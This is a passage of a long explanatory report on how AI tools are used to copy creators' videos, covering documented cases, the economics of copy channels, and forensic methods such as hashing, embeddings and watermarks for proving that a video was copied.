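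A paraphrase of a whole script keeps the facts and usually also the order of the points, the choice of examples and the places where the narrator pauses to explain something. If the documentary gives a wrong date, the copy probably will too, and a name that the transcription software got wrong may turn up in the new narration. Such errors can help show copying, because two people working independently from the same public records would rarely make the same ones.

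### Fine-tuning on one creator

An uploader can also adjust the model by fine-tuning it on a creator's pictures or scripts. The model can then produce new work in that creator's style without a reference input each time. The creator's work affects the output through the model's weights, but only because someone deliberately trained the model on it.

Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive. The usual shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted version is

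W′ = W + B · A

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, they hold only about 131,000 between them, or less than 1% as many. People can share the resulting file separately from the model, and anyone with the same model can plug it in.

A LoRA can teach a model one character, one person's face or one artist's style. LoRAs also have uses unrelated to imitation. *Wan-Animate* uses one to match lighting, and Wang and colleagues use one to change the viewpoint. The output of a style LoRA normally resembles a creator's work in general, not one identifiable piece. If the training set is very small, the output may also reproduce accidental details that the training pictures share, such as a signature or a lamp in the background.

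The best evidence on fine-tuning with a single creator's work comes from books. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programs to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

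For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They bought the e-books, cut them into short excerpts and had a model describe each one in order. They then trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, excluding from training the passages that the human writers had to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Based on the study's odds ratios, the writers favored the AI passage only about 29% of the time for style and 27% for quality when the AI was only prompted. After fine-tuning, they favored it an estimated 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, and general readers favored it an estimated 80% and 70% of the time. The writers' 74% for style corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16, which looks larger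 because it divides the AI passage's odds of winning, about 2.9 to 1, by the human passage's odds, about 1 to 2.9.

The fine-tuned passages shared few words with the originals (ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23). Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the passages made by prompting but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the AI price excludes the editing needed to turn raw text into a book.

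Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same reversal in a companion study. Expert judges preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. In interviews afterward, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human work.

These results show that a model can imitate an author's style cheaply without repeating the author's sentences. They don't show that it can write a good novel. Nor do they show that readers would choose its work over the author's own, because the human passages were imitations too. The findings may also not extend to most video creators, because even the cheapest of the 30 models probably trained on as much text as hundreds of 12-minute scripts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found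 that fine-tuning can also make commercial models, not only small ones, repeat long passages of copyrighted books word for word.

### What survives each route

The table shows each route used by itself, but many copies, including Copy B, combine several. "With sound" means the element survives only if the uploader keeps the original soundtrack, and a dash means the route doesn't involve that element.

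| Route | Frames | Movement | Wording | Facts | Voice | Style | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-image | Composition | – | – | – | – | Partly | |
| Image-to-video | First frame | No | – | – | – | Mostly | |
| Motion transfer | Rarely | Yes, with camera work and cuts | With sound | With sound | With sound | Pacing and camera work | |
| Replacing a person or face | Mostly | Yes | With sound | With sound | With sound | Yes | Copy A |
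| Voice cloning | – | – | No | No | Yes | Partly | Copy B (narration) |
| Voice conversion | – | – | Yes | Yes | No | Delivery | |
| Transcription and paraphrase | No | No | A little | Yes | No | Structure | Copy B (script) |
| Transcription and translation | No | No | In translation | Yes | No | Structure | |
| Fine-tuning or LoRA | Occasionally | Rarely | Occasionally | If the user supplies them | If trained on it | Yes | Copy C (possibly) |
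| Text prompt alone | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | If the user supplies them | No | Partly | Copy C (possibly) |

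## What the copies look like on video platforms and who profits

The documented cases of copying on video platforms take five forms: near-identical remakes, paraphrased scripts with synthetic narration, translated remakes, mass imitation of one viral video, and AI influencers built on real people's footage or voices. The forms overlap, and a single channel may post several of them.

### Haubursin's search for his copiers

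When Christophe Haubursin searched YouTube for one of his old Vox videos, he often found a copycat video right below it. Some of these copies were AI recreations that distorted his scripts and pictures, and others were near-identical remakes assembled from his own work. In October 2025 he released an 18-minute video about trying to find out who made them and whether they were legal.

He focused on What's Buzzing, the channel that drew mainly on Vox's catalog. Its credits resembled Vox's, but he couldn't confirm that they were genuine. Reverse image searches didn't reveal who ran the channel.

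Haubursin also consulted a copyright lawyer, who, according to Video Highlight's summary, told him to work out whether a copy had taken his original expression or only the facts. One example was the story of a 19th-century photographer who discovered why cats land on their feet. Anyone may explain that discovery, even someone who learned of it from a Vox video, but that freedom doesn't extend to copying Vox's narration or animation. This is discouraging for creators who recognize their own work in reworded form, many of whom feel that anyone who builds on their research should credit them.

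Haubursin sorted the copies into what he calls a plagiarism matrix, based on whether they are direct copies or AI-generated derivatives and how much effort they take. Reuploads take the least effort and shot-for-shot remakes the most. AI derivatives look new and take little work, though they may lack the original's depth.

However, the effort put into a copy is a poor guide to whether it infringes copyright. A painstaking remake may infringe as clearly as a reupload, and a ten-minute AI paraphrase may not infringe at all. Haubursin also started from his own videos, so we can't tell from his search how often people copy other creators.

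### Remakes, paraphrases and translations

A near-identical remake keeps the original's wording and order, and sometimes its title. Racinowska reported in *This guy copied my video WORD FOR WORD* that one YouTuber accused another of duplicating his video word for word under a matching title. People can make such a remake by hand. The AI version is the "reskinned" video, such as Copy A or the Mila Vasari clips made from Sophie Lloyd's guitar performances. Viewers have a harder time recognizing a reskinned video because the person, the most memorable thing in the frame, has changed.

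Synthetic narration lets an uploader turn any text into a video. In May 2025 the Daily Mail published Rob McGibbon's account of his estrangement from his late father. Within hours, a YouTube channel called The World News had turned it into a 14-minute video, as Storer reported in *Google ‘handling stolen goods’ with Youtube theft of paywalled news articles* (2025). An AI narrator read the whole article, about 2,000 words, over childhood photographs that McGibbon had supplied to the newspaper for a single use. The narration also introduced errors, such as calling the feud "violent", although McGibbon hadn't seen his father for 25 years.

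YouTube later removed the channel for spam rather than copyright infringement. Other channels had used AI narrators to read McGibbon's interview with the actress Felicity Kendal, and at least one of those videos was still online and carrying advertisements when Storer wrote.

The World News used nearly all of McGibbon's words, so its video is easy to compare with his article. A paraphrase like Copy B leaves much less to compare. The AI recreations of Haubursin's videos are closer to paraphrases because they reworked his scripts.

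Translated remakes, such as the Arabic ones Haubursin came across, are even harder for a creator to find, because a search in the original language may not return them. Few people would watch both versions, so a translated remake may take few views from the original. It may also give people a video they couldn't otherwise follow. It harms creators who planned their own dubbed versions, because someone else may already have the audience for them.

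### The imitations of "Storm"

Romain Gavras, one half of the duo GENER8ION, directed the music video "Storm," which came out on April 24, 2026. The Fader's *Yung Lean is pure chaos in “STORM” by GENER8ION* (2026) describes its setting as an all-boys British boarding school where the Swedish rapper Yung Lean plays a bully. In its best-known scene, Yung Lean stands smoking a cigarette while 66 boys dance around him. The video had passed six million views on YouTube by the time the Greek newspaper To Vima covered its spread on Instagram.

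Gavras shot "Storm" on 16-millimeter film in a single take. ROMBO Magazine's *Romain Gavras Says AI Copies of "Storm" Miss the Point* (2026) reports that he spent two months casting the dancers, who rehearsed for three days with the choreographer Damien Jalet, and that the shot took about 15 attempts. He said the budget was very low and that he worked for free.

About four months after the video's release, Higgsfield launched Genjutsu, a tool for transferring motion and swapping the people in a clip. In October Gavras discussed the resulting imitations with Vulture. Stereogum's *Romain Gavras Addresses Slop Copies Of GENER8ION & Yung Lean “Storm” Video* (2026) recounts the interview and reports that many people used Genjutsu to make their copies. At the tool's September prices, reworking a 30-second excerpt cost about $4 at the lowest resolution.

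The first imitation Gavras saw was one with dogs that his daughter showed him, and he thought it was cute. Then the trend became more provocative, with versions featuring Elon Musk, Kim Jong-un, Jeffrey Epstein and Hitler. Other users put in babies or grandmothers. Gavras said he felt sad for the people who had worked on the video, and that the trend "can make even good work look lame". Part of him wanted to quit filmmaking and grow olives in Greece.

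A few AI companies asked to license "Storm", and he refused on principle. He also looked into suing but concluded that it was impractical, because he would have had to sue each user who joined the trend, and many were anonymous. That conclusion doesn't show whether the imitations were lawful.

The imitations were part of the reason Gavras took the project to the MTV Video Music Awards in September, where Yung Lean performed the scene live. Gavras says none of the copies come close to the original because they lack Yung Lean's swagger and the inner life of a real dancer, but he wouldn't predict what the tools will do in a year.

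With Genjutsu, the user chooses which video to imitate. Higgsfield has partly automated that choice in another product. OpenAI says Higgsfield uses OpenAI's language models to study large numbers of short social videos, looking especially for those that gain shares faster than likes. Higgsfield turns the patterns it finds into presets, each with a set narrative structure, pacing and camera style, and adds about ten a day. A user can then produce a video that follows current trends from a single picture or idea. The presets reproduce what successful videos have in common, so perhaps no single creator has a complaint about them.

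### AI influencers built on real people

An AI influencer is an invented character who posts regularly under one name. Some are not based on a particular person, but News Baby was an AI copy of Dylan Page, who presents the news online as News Daddy. The account altered Page's own videos to show him as a baby speaking in a clone of his voice. It gained hundreds of thousands of followers, and imitators opened their own accounts copying Page and published tutorials on how to make them.

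Page flew to Portugal to meet News Baby's maker, a 25-year-old who said AI had made his skills as a 3D designer useless. News Daddy Archive's *I Tracked Down The Stranger Who Stole My Identity* (2026) transcribes their conversation. The maker said he chose Page because Page posted every day and people recognized him instantly. He acknowledged that at first he was "stealing" content Page had worked hard on.

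By the time of the visit, he was using ChatGPT to write new scripts. He had already given it many of Page's scripts. He searched for the day's news, gave ChatGPT a story and asked for a script in "Dylan style". He then asked whether it had made anything up, because it often did. When he tried to check one story against its named source, a Washington Post article, he ran into a paywall.

The account's maker guessed that about 30% of viewers still thought Page ran it. Page also found comments under his own videos from people who said they would wait for News Baby to cover the story.

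### What a copy costs and earns

Kevis, the uploader with six channels whom Haubursin interviewed, began with documentary-style videos and switched to republishing viral ones. He can put a new clip on each channel with a total of one hour's work.

Longer videos have also become cheap to make. Fortune (2025) profiled Adavia Davis, whose network of YouTube channels needs only about two hours of supervision a day. His most lucrative channel posts six-hour history videos for people to fall asleep to. *This 22-year-old college dropout is generating $700,000 a year*, AllMind's summary of the profile, puts the cost as low as $60 per video and monthly revenue at $40,000 to $60,000, against costs of about $6,500. The $700,000 is Fortune's estimate of his annual revenue and matches the top of that monthly range. These accounts don't show that Davis copies other people's videos, but an uploader who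 did could use the same methods and skip even more of the research.

TNW reports that one network paid actors only $26 a video to read scripts that appeared to be AI-generated. The network reached 45 million views before YouTube shut down 20 of its channels, following an investigation by Tani (2026), *Paid actors, AI writing*.

The number of views a video needs to cover its cost is

break-even views = 1,000 × cost / earnings per 1,000 views

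eBiz Facts' *$8K/Month From a New AI-Generated YouTube Channel* estimates that educational videos earn $5 to $14 per 1,000 views. These are rough figures from a website about online businesses. At $5, a $60 video breaks even at 12,000 views, and at $14 it needs only about 4,300. Remaking the 12-minute documentary as Copy A with Genjutsu would have cost at least $96 at September prices, so it would need between about 6,900 and 19,200 views. If the original had cost its maker $20,000 in time and travel, she would need between 1.4 million and 4 million.

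The calculation leaves out the uploader's time and assumes that the video carries advertisements throughout, which is optimistic for a copy. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) notes that YouTube revised its rules in July 2025 to catch "mass-produced and repetitious content". A rights holder may also get the video removed before it earns the full amount.

Most uploads also never find a large audience. The World News, the channel that copied McGibbon, had posted 16,000 videos and received 15 million views in 13 years, or fewer than 1,000 views per video. At the rates above, each video would earn about $5 to $13, enough to pay for a few minutes of automated work but not for a $60 production. A channel can also rely on occasional hits. If it makes twenty videos at $60 each, a single video with 86,000 to 240,000 views could cover the total cost of $1,200.

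Good AI video can still be expensive. Jonathan Laramy makes *Chloe vs History*, in which an AI-generated vlogger visits places like ancient Rome. Some episodes cost hundreds of pounds and take weeks to make, according to The Executive Brief's *Jonathan Laramy built Chloe vs. History from scratch*. Most of his 17 million views came from Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, but eBiz Facts attributes nearly all the money to three longer videos.

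Short clips earn little from advertising, so someone who makes a "Storm" imitation probably gains more from the followers it attracts, who can be worth a good deal. News Baby's maker spent $500 to $600 a month on AI tools, and sometimes another $200 to $300 on extra credits, but he earned money from collaborations and other AI work.

Uploaders can also buy an audience. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) studied YouTube accounts that change their identity and content while keeping their subscribers, including accounts listed for sale on the marketplace Fameswap. Most of the Fameswap channels kept gaining subscribers after the change, and YouTube hadn't suspended them.

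Platforms and toolmakers profit as well. YouTube sells advertisements on copied videos just as it does on the originals. Higgsfield raised $400 million in 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Journal du Net. Its customers are mostly brands and marketers, so the "Storm" trend probably brought it more publicity than revenue.

### Why a copy can draw more views than its source

What's Buzzing sometimes outdrew Vox, probably partly because an uploader who copies can stick to subjects that have already succeeded, while the original creator also pays for research that leads nowhere and videos that nobody watches. The copier can also try again with a new title or thumbnail. Mashable's *YouTube pulls the plug on popular AI-generated fake movie trailer channels* reports that one channel posted 23 versions of a fake *Fantastic Four* trailer, some of which outranked Marvel's official one.

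A copy may also be easier to get. McGibbon's article was behind a paywall, while the video was free.

Creators who spend months on each film also can't match the speed of AI production. Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, told 404 Media that someone with AI can now make in a day what used to take six months, though the results are often inaccurate. In *After One-Click Video* (2026), a team of professional video makers reports producing three to five videos a day, with one person checking each. They use a method that spread in autumn 2026, in which a language model writes a program that draws the frames.

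Creators would probably lose some of their audience to AI channels even if nobody copied their work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) cites research by Kim, Jin and Lee that found the loss of viewers' attention was particularly large for creators who didn't use generative AI.

### How common copying is

Counts of AI-made videos don't measure copying, because they include original work made with AI, such as *Chloe vs History*, and leave out copies that people made without AI. There appears to be no reliable estimate of how many videos on YouTube or TikTok are copies.

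The largest published view totals come from investigations of particular networks. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified 26 channels that posted political videos in English and Russian. Many of the videos were duplicates or near-duplicates of others in the network. DFRLab treated this as a sign of coordination, not as evidence that the channels had copied outsiders. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found 24 channels that posted mostly AI-generated legal and police content and had more than 1.7 billion views in total. These totals show how large an audience AI channels can reach, but they don't measure the share of YouTube that is AI-made, because the investigators went looking for such channels.

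*YouTube strikes down channels after investigation into “bizarre” AI content for kids* (Bennett, 2026) repeats a report that 20% of YouTube's content comes from "AI slop". The number is of little use without a definition of slop or a description of the sample.

*Chameleon Channels* used a better method, a large random sample of YouTube channels. It estimated that 0.24% to 0.25% of them changed identity between January and March 2025, and that channels using AI were more likely to do so. But a channel that changes identity may post entirely original videos, so these estimates don't measure copying.

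The explainer videos that language models draw with code make counting even harder. They don't come from a video-generation model, so software that looks for traces of one would probably miss them. *After One-Click Video* notes that the platforms have published no numbers for these videos.

A proper estimate would require researchers to draw a random sample of videos and search for an earlier source for each. Even then, they would have to decide whether using the same facts counts as copying.

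### How uploaders see it

Some uploaders see reuse as an ordinary part of making online videos. Haubursin found tutorials that explain how to reuse other people's work legally, along with tools that alter a video just enough to avoid detection. The tutorials and the tools are aimed at different people, since an uploader who believes the reuse is legal has less reason to hide it.

There is a reasonable case for tolerating these copies, since dances, jokes and formats spread on video platforms because people redo them. A dancing-dog "Storm" is funny partly because viewers recognize the original, and Page also found News Baby funny at first. The case is weaker for a channel like What's Buzzing, whose videos are most effective with people who have never seen the Vox version.

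News Baby's maker described his work mainly as a way to earn a living after AI had taken his previous job. He said he would probably have stopped if Page had asked him to at the start. But he recalled nearly stopping, then deciding to carry on, after Page said publicly that he disliked the account. When Page asked what he would do now, he gave no clear answer.

Laramy defends his own videos by saying he doesn't hide their use of AI. That answers a complaint about deception, but viewers can't tell from an AI label whose work went into a video.

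Some people who make AI videos also object when others copy their work. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 254 comments on 41 videos from OpenAI's Sora, a platform that encouraged users to remix one another's work. Some commenters accused others of stealing their videos or the exact wording of their prompts, and advised creators to keep good prompts secret. Another was willing to allow remixes with credit, writing, "Tag me if you remix, don't pretend it's yours." The sample is too small to show how widespread these views were.

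## How to show that a video was copied

To show copying, a creator has to establish that the uploader worked from her video rather than making something similar independently. This doesn't prove that the copying was unlawful. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, Rural had planted invented listings to catch copiers, and four of those listings appeared in Feist's directory. Feist had clearly copied, but it won because copyright didn't protect Rural's listings.

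Few uploaders admit copying as openly as News Baby's maker did, so a creator usually has to prove it indirectly, by showing that the uploader had access to the original and that the videos share details that would be very unlikely to appear in independent work.

### The "Shroom Clouds" accusation

In October 2026, the visual-effects artist Cache Bunny accused the American rapper A$AP Rocky's team of using AI to copy footage from 2019. According to Stereogum's *A$AP Rocky Accused Of Plagiarizing Part Of AI-Assisted "Shroom Clouds" Video* (2026), the disputed shot comes 2 minutes and 25 seconds into the video for "Shroom Clouds" and shows Rocky in a psychedelic tunnel. Rocky directed the video with Aisultan Seitov and Pietro Biz Biasia. Cache Bunny and Ari Fararooy directed the 2019 footage, which features the German parkour athlete Jason Paul.

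Cache Bunny alleges that the team fed the footage into an AI tool and changed Paul into Rocky. "They left our original grass and shadow intact," the artist wrote. The credits for "Shroom Clouds" list AI artists named Spike, Red and Ces, so the production apparently used AI, but not necessarily on the tunnel shot. Washington (2026), in *A$AP Rocky Faces Plagiarism Accusations Over “Shroom Clouds” Visual*, reports that online critics also suspect digital compositing, which can put a new person into old footage without AI.

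gen-ai.news' *Videographers Claim ASAP Rocky Used AI to Rip Off Their Work* (2026), a summary of a report by the photography site PetaPixel, lists the athlete among the accusers. Rocky's side doesn't appear to have replied in public. A few days before the video came out, Rocky said in an interview about AI in music that he prefers to do things himself, "practically", but he wasn't responding to this accusation.

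### Save the evidence, then establish dates and access

An uploader can delete a video or make it private as soon as someone complains, so the creator should save the evidence before making contact. She should save the video at the best available quality, along with its address, upload date, view count, description, credits and comments. She should also save the channel's permanent ID, because some channels later change their names and content.

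A cryptographic hash can help show that a saved video file is genuine. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one pixel produces a completely different string. If a creator emails the string to a lawyer the day she saves the file, she can later prove that she hasn't edited it since.

A filmmaker's own camera files, drafts and project files matter as much as the copy. They show how she made the film and make technical comparison easier. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) tested methods for identifying which of six commercial AI tools had processed a picture. A method that used the retained original was right 51% of the time, compared with 22% and 37% for two methods that used only the output, and about 17% for guessing.

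Dates establish which video came first, but sources can disagree about them. Stereogum dates the single "Shroom Clouds" to October 19, while Cowen (2026), in *ASAP Rocky's "Shroom Clouds" Gets Official Release Ahead of 'Disc 2'*, gives October 16. The three-day difference doesn't matter here because the other footage is seven years older, but it could decide a dispute between two channels covering the same news story.

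Access means the uploader had a reasonable chance to see the original. Fararooy posted the 2019 footage publicly on Instagram, so anyone on Rocky's team could have seen it, though that doesn't show anyone did. Messages, download records or a project file containing the clip would be much better evidence. A creator normally has to sue to get these from an unwilling uploader.

### Compare the videos shot by shot

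NPR's analysis of another video is a good model for the comparison. In May 2026, FBI director Kash Patel posted a promotional video set to the instrumental version of the Beastie Boys' "Sabotage". Brumfiel (2026), in *Did FBI Director Kash Patel use AI to rip off the Beastie*, describes how NPR compared it with the song's 1994 music video and found at least six clips that recreated the original's shots frame by frame. Whoever made the promotional video almost certainly had access to the original, since they chose the same song.

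In one shot, a person with a megaphone jumps between roofs. The telephone lines and the dirt on the building are in exactly the same places as in the "Sabotage" footage from more than 30 years earlier. Someone paying homage to that video might well film a rooftop jump, but wouldn't reproduce the dirt on the building.

NPR also noted differences. Grilles visible in some windows in the 1994 video were missing from the FBI's version, and one telephone line seemed to pass through the character's head. Hany Farid, an expert on digital image analysis at the University of California, Berkeley, thought someone had most likely fed screenshots or short clips into an image-to-video model. He thought it possible but less likely that the model had reproduced the shots from its training data. The FBI didn't answer NPR's questions.

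A creator can do the same with two video players and a spreadsheet. For each shot, she should note the time in both videos, what matches, what differs and any innocent explanation. The uploader will probably point out any differences she omits, so leaving them out would make the comparison look stronger only at first.

Timing deserves its own column because it often survives when the pictures change. Suppose two 30-second passages each have eight cuts, and all eight fall within a tenth of a second of each other. If the second editor had placed the cuts at random, the chance of any one of them landing that close to a cut in the first passage would be about

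8 × 0.2 / 30 ≈ 5%

and the chance of all eight doing so would be less than one in ten billion. Real editors don't cut at random, so the true odds are less extreme. Two people cutting to the beat of the same song could easily match several times.

The grass and the shadow are the right details to examine in "Shroom Clouds". No two patches of grass have the same arrangement of blades, and a shadow depends on the performer's body and pose and the positions of the sun and camera. If the shadow beneath Rocky has the same shape as Paul's in the 2019 footage, someone almost certainly worked from that footage. However, the side-by-side comparison that spread online came from one of the accusers, and compression can blur grass into a general texture. An independent analyst with the best available files could check the claim much more reliably.

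### Rule out a common source

Two videos can match because both draw on a common source. They may use the same archive photograph, stock clip, public record or editing template, or their makers may have chosen the same preset in an AI tool. The creator should search for an earlier source for every match on her list and cross out those that have one. She will find many of these sources through reverse image search and in stock libraries.

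Another innocent explanation is that the two videos used the same technique. The 2019 footage came from a GoPro Fusion, a camera that records in every direction at once, and editing software can wrap such footage into a tunnel. Another team could produce a similar tunnel without seeing this one, though not with the same grass and shadow. Rocky's team might also have licensed the footage from someone it believed owned the rights. Nothing published suggests this, but a license would change the accusation completely.

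Production records, like those from Rocky's earlier "Helicopter" video, could settle the matter. Complex's *ASAP Rocky Says New Video Isn't AI-Generated, But It Is 'Generational'* (2026) reports that he denied in January 2026 that the video was AI-generated. Radiance Fields' *A$AP Rocky Releases Helicopter Music Video featuring Gaussian Splatting* describes a shoot in which 56 cameras filmed performers hanging from wires and recorded more than 10 terabytes of raw data. If comparable files exist for the tunnel shot, they would be a convincing answer to Cache Bunny.

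### Why signs of AI are weak evidence

Knowing whether a video is AI-generated, which people often ask first, doesn't show whether it was copied. Viewers can also misjudge whether AI was used. When Olivia Rodrigo and Chappell Roan released the video for "Expectations" in October 2026, fans pointed to distorted hands and missing arms as proof of AI. Farrell and Lapatine (2026) report in *Olivia Rodrigo Shuts Down Accusations About AI Video With “Expectations” BTS Footage* that Rodrigo's official fan channel responded a little over a day later with footage of hand-drawn characters and the analog television screens used for the graphics.

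Detection software isn't reliable enough to settle such arguments either. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), a standard video-classification model averaged about 52 on videos from a group of mostly commercial generators, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) presents a better method, which averaged 91% accuracy, but reports that rival methods tended to label real videos as fake.

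AI-video detectors that score well on one collection of clips may do worse on another. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, set several detectors to flag 5% of the real clips in one collection as AI-generated, but each flagged at least 15% of the real clips in another. Resetting the threshold for the new collection fixed this, but the detectors then caught fewer AI videos.

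### Fingerprints and perceptual hashes

Platforms have too many videos to compare by eye, so they use software. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) explains that perceptual hashing gives similar pictures similar hashes. The software compares an upload's perceptual hash with those of registered originals and reports a match if they are close enough. A cryptographic hash would not work for this because recompressing a video changes the hash completely.

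One common version of a perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a small gray square and separates its broad patterns of light and dark from the fine detail. It keeps 64 numbers describing the broad patterns and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The distance between two pictures is the number of positions at which their 64 digits differ.

*MONET* (2026) used this method to remove more than 21 million duplicates from a collection of pictures. Pictures whose hashes differed by two digits were usually indistinguishable by eye. The method still matched copies after resizing, mild recompression and small overlays, but flips, crops and color shifts could prevent a match. It also sometimes matched unrelated pictures with similar layouts and colors, even when their hashes differed by only one digit.

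A video fingerprint reduces the risk of a coincidental match by using many frames in order. One matching frame could be a coincidence, but a hundred in the same sequence almost never are. Audio fingerprints similarly compare patterns of pitch and time. YouTube's Content ID uses this kind of matching to compare uploaded videos with files that rights holders supply.

### Embeddings

Replacing a person or restyling a scene can change too much of the picture for an ordinary hash to match. Newer systems use an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model produces to describe a picture's content and composition. The model is trained to produce similar lists for altered versions of the same picture, so a crop or a color change affects the match much less.

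Software usually compares two embeddings, u and v, by the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a platform can save space by converting them into short hashes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to 96 binary digits and treats two images as a match when enough of their digits agree.

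Embeddings also capture meaning, so two different films of the same bridge may have a high similarity score. A creator can use high scores to find possible copies, but she still has to compare details such as dirt and shadows in the two videos.

### How well matching finds altered copies

Recent tests are encouraging, though most are small. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* used 50 copyrighted concepts, mostly recognizable characters, with five pictures of each. The researchers animated the pictures with AI and tested whether embeddings could link the videos to the pictures. The software identified 138 of 139 copies and flagged none of the 112 videos made without the pictures.

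However, the copies and the clean videos came from different generators, so the software may have partly learned to tell the generators apart. It also averages the embeddings of all the frames, which discards their order. A video played backward would get the same score, and a copied dance with a new dancer and setting could go undetected. The researchers describe a match as a signal for human or legal review, not a finding of infringement.

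Finding the right source among many similar videos is harder. In *Chameleon*, Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave commercial video tools the first and last frames of real five-second clips and written descriptions. They trimmed about half a second from one or both ends of the generated videos and used several embedding models to search for the source clips. The best models ranked the right clip first about 73% of the time and in the top three 90% of the time.

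News clips were easiest to trace, probably because studio sets and on-screen text remained visible in the copies. Product recommendations were hardest because many show similar rooms and objects. Every AI video in the test had a source among the candidates, so the results don't show how often the software would falsely match an original video to a source.

A more direct test is to check whether one picture was made from another. *EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that if someone edited picture A into picture B, repeating the edit should give something close to B. The software describes both pictures in words, turns the descriptions into an editing instruction and runs it on A with each of several AI tools. It also runs the instruction on B, which should barely change if the same tool made the original edit. A classifier then judges whether the results are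 similar enough to B to indicate that B came from A.

EditTrack was 98.3% accurate when its training had included every editing tool in the test. When the researchers left one tool out of training, it still detected 91% of that tool's edits, but it wrongly flagged about 22% of the pairs with no editing link, although they had set the threshold to flag only 10%. New editing tools appear constantly, so the second test is closer to the situation most creators face. EditTrack works on still images, so a creator would have to apply it to selected frames of a video.

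### Provenance records, watermarks and AI labels

Cameras and editing programs that support C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, can attach a signed record to a file. The record can list the camera or software that produced the file and any edits, and the signature reveals later tampering. If the record has a trusted timestamp, it can help a creator prove when she finished her film.

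SynthID, Google's watermark for AI output, makes small changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but Google's detector can find. If the detector finds the watermark, that is good evidence that a tool using SynthID made or altered at least part of the video. A video with no detectable watermark may still have been made or altered with AI, because many tools don't use SynthID and heavy editing can damage the watermark.

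YouTube and TikTok require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-generated material, and sometimes add AI labels themselves. An uploader who is hiding a copy has a reason not to disclose the use of AI.

None of these normally identifies the work that an uploader copied. C2PA comes closest, because a record can list the files that went into an edit as "ingredients". But the editing tool has to record them, and the entry may identify only a downloaded file, not the film or its owner. An uploader can also remove the record by screen-recording the video.

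A creator can put an invisible watermark in her video before publishing it. If the watermark turns up in someone else's video, it points to the source. Jiang and colleagues tested this with still pictures and found the owner's watermark in only about 65% of the AI-edited versions. One of the five editing tools defeated the watermark completely.

### Why automatic removal goes wrong

Even accurate matching software can make more false accusations than correct ones when copies are rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1% are copies. Its software detects 95% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

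- True matches: 10,000 × 95% = 9,500
- False matches: 990,000 × 1% = 9,900

Only 49% of the 19,400 flagged videos are copies. If the platform automatically removed every flagged video, it would take down more non-copies than copies and still miss 500 copies.

The balance depends heavily on how common copies are and how strict the software is:

| Copies among uploads | Copies detected | False alarms | True matches | False matches | Flags that are correct |
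|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |

The last row shows the benefit of a stricter threshold, though it misses 2,000 copies. Small tests can't establish whether software is that precise. The software for animated characters correctly cleared all 112 clean videos, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 2.6%. At that rate, the platform in the first row would have more than 25,000 false matches.

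Automatic removal is easiest to defend for long, continuous matches of sound or picture, because coincidences of that kind are very rare. Weaker matches need human review. At five minutes each, reviewing 19,400 videos would take about 1,600 hours, which helps explain why platforms are tempted to skip this step. Even a correct match may be a licensed use, a parody or a video from the creator's own second channel.

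The same software can be much more dependable when a creator uses it. If she searches for her film's title and 10 of the 50 results are copies, the software should flag nine or ten of them and, on average, fewer than one video that isn't a copy.

### Copies A, B and C

Copy A should be the easiest to prove. The tool replaced the documentary's presenter, but shots without her, such as maps and landscapes, may have gone through unchanged, and ordinary hashes could match them. If the uploader kept the soundtrack, an audio fingerprint could match that too. The creator should also compare the presenter's scenes in both videos, looking for the same cuts, gestures and accidental background details. Archive clips that the creator licensed from someone else aren't evidence of copying, because the uploader could have obtained them from the same source.

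Copy B has new pictures and a new recording, so visual matching and audio fingerprints will probably find nothing. The creator needs to compare the scripts. She can number the points in her documentary and mark where each appears in the copy. Ten points can go in more than 3.6 million orders, so a shared order can suggest copying. But two videos that tell the same story chronologically would share an order anyway, so matches are the strongest evidence where she departed from chronology.

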